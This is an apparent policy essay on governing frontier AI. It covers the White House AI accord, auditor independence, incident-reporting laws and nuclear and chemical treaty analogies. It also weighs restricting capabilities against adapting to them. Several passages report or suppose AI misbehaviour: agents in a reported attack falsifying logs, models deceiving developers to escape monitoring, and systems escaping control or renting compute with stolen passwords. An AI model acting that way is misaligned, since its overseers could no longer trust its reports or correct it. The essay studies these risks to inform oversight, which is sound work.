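The Accord's wording is weak. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments examines it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove a company broke such a promise. The negotiator found the word "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

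That criticism is slightly too harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the closing passage, which also says that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that doesn't.

#### What has happened since

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

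The companies met administration officials on 3 December and accepted the first dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
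| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates are an improvement, because in January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due, and the Accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so each company could hire a different auditor to apply a different test.

#### How it compares

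| | INPO | Responsible Care at first | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Nobody from outside | An auditor that each company hires |
| Who learns the result | The plant's managers and rival chief executives | Nobody | The company's own board committee |
| What a bad result costs | Higher premiums, and pressure from other chief executives | Nothing | Nothing |
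| Regulator in the background | A federal agency that can shut plants | Federal pollution rules | No federal AI regulator |

The Accord goes further than the original Responsible Care by calling for outside auditors. But it has no equivalent of the INPO meeting where a chief executive has to explain a bad grade to competitors, and it gives insurers and regulators no role. King and Lenox's result suggests that the least careful signer will benefit most from the group's shared reputation while doing the least to earn it. The easiest way for the companies to avoid this would be to show each other the auditors' findings, with trade secrets removed.

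### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

In July, an embedded evaluator with access to the test logs might have noticed the message board before Hugging Face noticed the attack. An annual auditor would have arrived months too late. An embedded evaluator can also help establish what the company knew, because they can see a staff warning on the day someone writes it.

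The closest precedent is the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for a regulator that can shut a plant. An evaluator whom a company invites can lose access after an unwelcome finding, so a pledge needs to state whom the evaluator may tell, whether the company can edit the report, and who can end the arrangement. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a federal system that places independent examiners inside companies. Government agencies would define the hazards, and companies that hide known risks would face penalties.

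#### Who should pay the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

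In their 2013 paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. But under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is the arrangement that did badly in Gujarat.

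*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses the same problem by proposing an "auditor of auditors". The United States created one for company accounts in 2002, after Enron's auditors approved misleading figures. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Frontier AI auditing*, outsiders still have no reliable way to verify AI companies' safety claims, and the most demanding kinds of audit still need technical work.

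#### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei also called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, and a good motive is not a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

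That strictness is justified because companies could use a private agreement about the pace of development to agree on how little to spend on safety. In 1969, American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of a similar conspiracy to delay pollution controls.

Agreements on testing standards, or on reporting incidents to each other, are much safer legally than a joint slowdown because courts weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. For a joint slowdown, companies would want an antitrust exemption from Congress, like the one it granted in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. They could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would sue. Neither is likely to help soon, since Trump has rejected calls to slow down.

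### What law adds

A law also binds companies that would never have signed a pledge, and it can penalize failure to report. Several laws already require developers of the most capable models to report incidents or accept audits.

| Law | Date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
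| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety plans, and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | An independent audit of compliance every year |

Tam, in *United States*, adds that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

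These laws might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify logs, but OpenAI could argue either way about whether that showed such a risk.

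The European rule has a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm to people, property, infrastructure and basic rights, so a break-in that damages nothing physical may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the European Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The guidelines matter because only the Commission enforces these rules, but a court could still read the law more narrowly. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is hurt.

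Another weakness is that a check just before release could come too late, because the 2026 incidents happened during testing and training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Google has proposed a federal watchdog that would follow the example of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit models for tests up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of operating in the United States. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues more generally that rules must cover what companies do internally with advanced models.

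#### Who could stop a dangerous project

Companies and governments differ most over the power to halt a model. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and a federal court in Washington would decide.

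A high threshold protects companies from orders like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June. But none of the incidents described above clearly reached that threshold, so the government would have had to rely on the companies to pause voluntarily. OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would build a national framework on the state laws and strengthen the federal centre that tests AI models.

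California's governor has recommended much stronger powers. Wiblin reports that under the proposals, the state could order a model shut down in an emergency, place independent evaluators permanently at every major AI company, and limit the compute that a company lets AI systems use for AI research. These are only recommendations to the legislature, which returns on 7 December. Wiblin supports them but expects a court challenge.

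#### Limits that an auditor can check

In Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that AI development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, companies can report and independent auditors can check. Such constraints would suit an international agreement because other governments could rely on the results.

Existing laws require reports and, from 2028, audits, but they impose few constraints. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. An auditor can show that a developer broke the promises in its framework, but a reckless developer can promise very little. California's proposed limit on compute for AI research is closer to what Martin and Kelly have in mind, because an auditor can check the hours that the chips ran against a fixed number.

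State laws also can't do much about a Chinese developer with no business in America. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present, and proposes an international standards body modelled on the ones that govern global finance. If that body adopted a common definition of a reportable incident, the United States and China could report such incidents to each other through the channel they set up in September.

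## What restriction achieves, and the case for adapting instead

Inspections, vetting and audits are expensive, and whether they are worth the money depends on what would happen without them. Nobody can observe that, but researchers have tried to estimate it for the NPT.

### Testing the effect of a treaty

*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a conclusive test of the treaty's effect, which would be to rerun history without it and compare the number of nuclear states. Failing that, a lottery could decide which countries joined. In reality, governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb have the least reason to stay out.

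An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons, and each of the other 20 has a 30% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given decade. All 80 uninterested countries and 5 of the interested ones join a treaty that has no effect on anyone's behaviour. We would expect 1.5 programmes among the 85 members, a rate of under 2%, and 4.5 among the 15 outsiders, a rate of 30%. Comparing the two rates would make the treaty look highly effective.

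Researchers can't rely on countries to say which kind they are. A government that joined reluctantly, under pressure from its allies, has good reason to claim that it never wanted a bomb. Another government may have joined sincerely, but its successor may regret the decision and keep the inspectors only because expelling them would attract too much attention.

Matthew Fuhrmann, who also studied the effects of peaceful nuclear help, tried to correct for this with Yonatan Lupu in 2016. They worked in three steps:

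1. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT.
2. They matched members with non-members that looked very similar on these measures. The unit was one country in one year, so the same country could appear many times.
3. They compared how often the two matched groups pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. If those chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about half of non-members would pursue a weapon within ten years (1 − 0.9335^10 ≈ 0.50), compared with about 11% of members.

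The matching accounts only for factors that researchers can measure. No dataset records a country's secret wish for a bomb, which affects both whether it joins and whether it later cheats. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

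Other studies are less encouraging. Of 13 that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, 6 found less proliferation among NPT members, and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have built a bomb, so changing the dates assigned to one or two secret programmes can change a study's conclusion.

The history of individual members offers some support for the treaty. According to the companion piece, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn. However, North Korea did much of the preparatory work while it was still a member. Overall, the NPT probably reduced proliferation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

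### Kennedy's forecast and today's nine

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine nuclear states, well below the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The difference is not a reliable measure of the NPT's effect, because Kennedy's forecast might not have come true even without the treaty. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, objects that more recent predictions of a nuclear cascade took little account of research on why countries had given up the bomb. Kennedy's estimate may have been too high for the same reason.

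More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons at some point, and many of them stopped for reasons that had little to do with the treaty's text. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval reprinted in Russian, gives these examples:

| Countries | What the essay credits |
|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | American pressure, combined with promises of protection and access to markets |
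| Iraq, Syria | Israeli air strikes |
| Libya | Long pressure from the United States and Britain |
| Sweden, Switzerland | The cost of a programme |
| Argentina, Brazil | A turn to democracy and regional cooperation |
| South Africa | Political change at the end of apartheid, after it had built six warheads |

The essay overstates what air strikes achieve, since Iraq responded to the 1981 attack with a larger secret programme. It also separates the treaty from American pressure too sharply. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to give up its weapons plans, and membership turned a private promise into one that inspectors could check.

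Still, the list suggests that a treaty is not enough by itself. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to bear the pressure, and they got it. The essay also attributes the 81 years without nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

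### Chemical weapons: destroyed, but no longer much wanted

The Chemical Weapons Convention has produced a more tangible result. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed them all under OPCW inspection. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munitions in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of an entire class of weapons.

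The 72,000 tonnes include only what governments chose to declare, so we can't tell from that figure how much remains. Syria kept using sarin after it had supposedly given up its stock. When its government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, far more than Syria had admitted to. The Salisbury attack came six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its entire stock. Egypt, Israel and North Korea never became members.

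It is also unclear how much of the destruction the treaty caused. Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons in 1985, 12 years before the treaty took effect. *Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) finds that states have often disposed of weapons they no longer needed, but have almost never given up weapons they still valued. By the 1990s, chemical weapons had become much less useful to great powers with nuclear weapons and precise missiles. Nuclear weapons remain useful to those powers, and in the spring of 2026 the NPT's members failed to agree on a final text at a third consecutive review conference.

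Williams's pattern suggests that any agreement asking the leading countries to delete their best AI models would be hard to achieve. Governments and companies value those models more every year. Even a government that agreed to delete a model would have trouble proving that no copy remained, whereas inspectors in Kentucky could watch a rocket being cut up.

### How much carries over to AI

The findings on the NPT are the most relevant to AI, but that treaty has inspectors and members willing to punish cheats. One explanation for its effect is that members learn more about each other's behaviour, which makes cheating riskier. An AI agreement could work the same way if it monitored large chip clusters. Neither the White House Accord nor the oral agreement from Shenzhen lets one government check on another, so they could not have this effect.

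The *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval's reprint, stresses three differences between AI and nuclear technology that Hatz also lists.

#### Traceability

Inspectors can trace and count nuclear material much better than they can the components of an AI system. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

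The usual reply is that chips can be traced, but tracking them can only limit who makes dangerous models and does little to limit who ends up with them. Even AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which finds no AI equivalent of plutonium, accepts that computing power comes closest. However, each additional bomb needs more plutonium, while a trained model can be copied without being trained again.

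#### Private ownership

Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to hurry, and they move faster than regulators do.

This differs from the nuclear case but not from the chemical one, since the OPCW already inspects private chemical factories. However, the chemical industry supported the treaty partly because nerve gas was not part of its business. The model that an AI treaty would restrict may be a company's main product.

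#### Breadth of use

Because AI is spreading through almost every industry and the armed forces, a wide ban would do great harm, and a narrow one would cause constant disputes over what it covers. Even a narrow ban on AI hacking capabilities would hurt the people who fix software.

The essay also argues that the public probably won't demand strict controls. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, but the break-ins of 2026 were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage.

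War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. A president who launches a nuclear weapon causes the harm directly, but an AI company that releases a model may cause harm much later, through strangers who misuse it. Nuclear history has no equivalent of releasing a powerful technology for anyone to use and improve. For AI, the realistic aim is often to delay a capability's spread, because preventing it permanently is too hard.

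### How much delay there is

Secrecy gave the United States a four-year lead with the atomic bomb, from its first test in 1945 to the Soviet one in 1949. Soviet spies had copied much of the design. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied this history, thinks AI companies would do no better even with the security of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Key ideas would still leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

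For AI, a useful measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, because after that no company can withdraw the capability. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure is the average since January on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

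Hacking ability can spread at a different speed from general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published its first analysis of this in July 2026.

| What the tests measured | Source and date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
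| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could really be closer to eight. According to the same analysis, tests could also overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models for testing may run them badly.

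The average lag can also understate the lag on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 flaws from the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test. Kimi did much worse and failed at the most difficult stages of an attack, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A country worried about attacks on its power grid should care more about that result than about the average lag.

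Restrictions account for only part of the lag between closed and open-weight models. Most of it exists because the leading companies keep their weights closed, and it would be close to zero if they released them on the first day. Export controls on chips may lengthen the lag and distillation may shorten it, but nobody knows by how much. Criminals might also get a capability before open-weight models have it, by stealing a closed model's weights or getting around its safeguards, or later, if they have to wait for a version that runs on cheap equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

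### What a delay is worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag in hacking ability a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. Its value depends on how fast they work:

days of protection = lag − (days to get access + days to find flaws + days to install repairs)

Suppose that the lag is 120 days and that one group of defenders is quicker than another:

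| Stage | Fast defenders | Slow defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the vetting and get access | 15 days | 40 days |
| Find and confirm the flaws | 30 days | 40 days |
| Write, test and install the repairs | 45 days | 70 days |
| Total | 90 days | 150 days |
| Protection before attackers catch up | 30 days | None |

The fast defenders finish 30 days before attackers can use a comparable open-weight model, while the slow ones remain exposed for 30 days after that point. If the lag were 210 days, about the top of AISI's range, even the slow defenders would have 60 days to spare. Under either lag, the slow defenders would gain 25 days if the company vetted them as quickly as it vetted the fast group. Extending the lag by 25 days through better enforcement of export controls would help them just as much, but would probably be a lot harder.

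Some defenders take much longer than others to install a fix. If most organisations install it within 90 days but a hospital takes a year, the hospital remains exposed for about 275 days after the others are protected. Delay may also be dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where to look. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Once a fix is public, defenders may therefore have only days to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw.

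#### What vetted defenders have found

Anthropic says that the organisations in Project Glasswing, which had access to Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by October through its own scanning of open-source software. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

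These totals come from a company that sells the model, and they count the flaws defenders found, not the ones they fixed. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the fix can fail. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new weaknesses.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two. This could mean that the repairs arrived in time, but it could also be normal, because attackers never exploit the great majority of published flaws, whoever finds them. A better test would be the share of high-severity flaws that users had fixed before open-weight models could find them. If Anthropic asked its partners for that number, governments could judge whether vetted access was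 worth its risks.

### The case for adapting

Some researchers conclude that society should put most of its effort into living safely with capabilities that will spread anyway.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* that reaching a new capability first takes enormous resources, but the cost then falls quickly. A government that wanted to keep the capability scarce would have to control more computers and more people every year, until it was monitoring ordinary users. Toner thinks this would be unrealistic and dangerously authoritarian.

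Her alternative starts from the same facts. Because the first developers are few and the rest need time to catch up, society gets what she calls an adaptation buffer. When a leading model first shows a dangerous capability, governments and companies should expect it to become widely available soon and use the interval to prepare, for example by repairing software, screening DNA orders, or improving outbreak detection. The calculation above is one way to judge whether the buffer is long enough.

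Toner's proposal is more compatible with restriction than her essay's title suggests. The buffer exists because the first developers don't publish their weights, and chip controls or better security could lengthen it. She mainly rejects the hope of making it permanent.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think nonproliferation would make the world more fragile. Nonproliferation works only if every capable developer in the world complies, so one leak can defeat it. Keeping powerful models in a few licensed companies also means fewer people can study them and creates single points of failure. The June 2026 order is an example, since one letter about one company's models cut off defenders everywhere.

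Advocates of adaptation would put the defences closer to the harm. A model asked to write a friendly email about an unpaid invoice can't determine whether the request comes from an accountant or a fraudster, but an email filter can detect a link to a fake bank. Such defences also work against criminals who use a stolen model or none at all, and they are useful even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

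Open-weight models can help defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, to help protect itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. If a policy had reserved strong models for approved users, Hugging Face might have had to wait for approval during the attack.

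Fist and colleagues would combine restriction and adaptation. They recommend technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption, and a longer American lead over China to buy time for managing the risks. If AI research became dangerously automated, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came.

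### Where adaptation falls short

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The hospital may run equipment whose maker no longer exists, or systems it can never switch off. A software company can follow advice to adapt much more easily than a water utility with one technician can. Governments that rely on adaptation will have to pay for it.

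#### Engineered pandemics

Defence is hardest when the harm spreads faster than anyone can respond. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. In 2020, it took almost 11 months from the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of a thoroughly tested vaccine, by far the fastest ever. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. If infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in that time (2^20 ≈ 1.05 million), before the public received any doses.

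Defenders could prepare before an attack by stockpiling good masks, cleaning indoor air, monitoring sewage for unknown viruses, and requiring that DNA orders be screened. But these measures take years to put in place, so a buffer of four to eight months would be far too short. Some defences may never be complete, since an attacker needs only one pathogen that they miss.

This is a strong reason to restrict biological capabilities more tightly than hacking. Doing so also hinders fewer people, because far fewer need help with dangerous viruses than with software flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that someone who wants to cause a pandemic still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and that controls on those work however AI develops. But that holds only if the controls exist, and DNA screening remains voluntary in the United States and Britain. Until that changes, keeping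 the most capable biological models closed provides protection that other defences should provide.

#### Loss of control

Toner's argument is about misuse, where a capability starts with a few careful holders and later reaches dangerous ones. It doesn't cover a system that escapes its first developer's control. In that case there is no buffer, because the accident happens to the people who would normally have a head start. The July attack was a small example of this, since it came from inside a leading company's own test.

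Many security specialists think ordinary precautions can handle this too. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends limiting what agents may do and watching for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

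Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could hide on thousands of home computers. But a model with stolen passwords or money might rent the machines it needs in a data centre. Tait's argument also weakens over time, because models need less and less equipment to reach a given level of ability.

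If these specialists are right, better isolation and monitoring inside the companies would deal with most of the danger. If they are wrong, email filters and faster repairs won't be enough. An agreement that only stops capabilities from spreading won't be enough either, because the developer that loses control may be one the agreement allowed to have the model.
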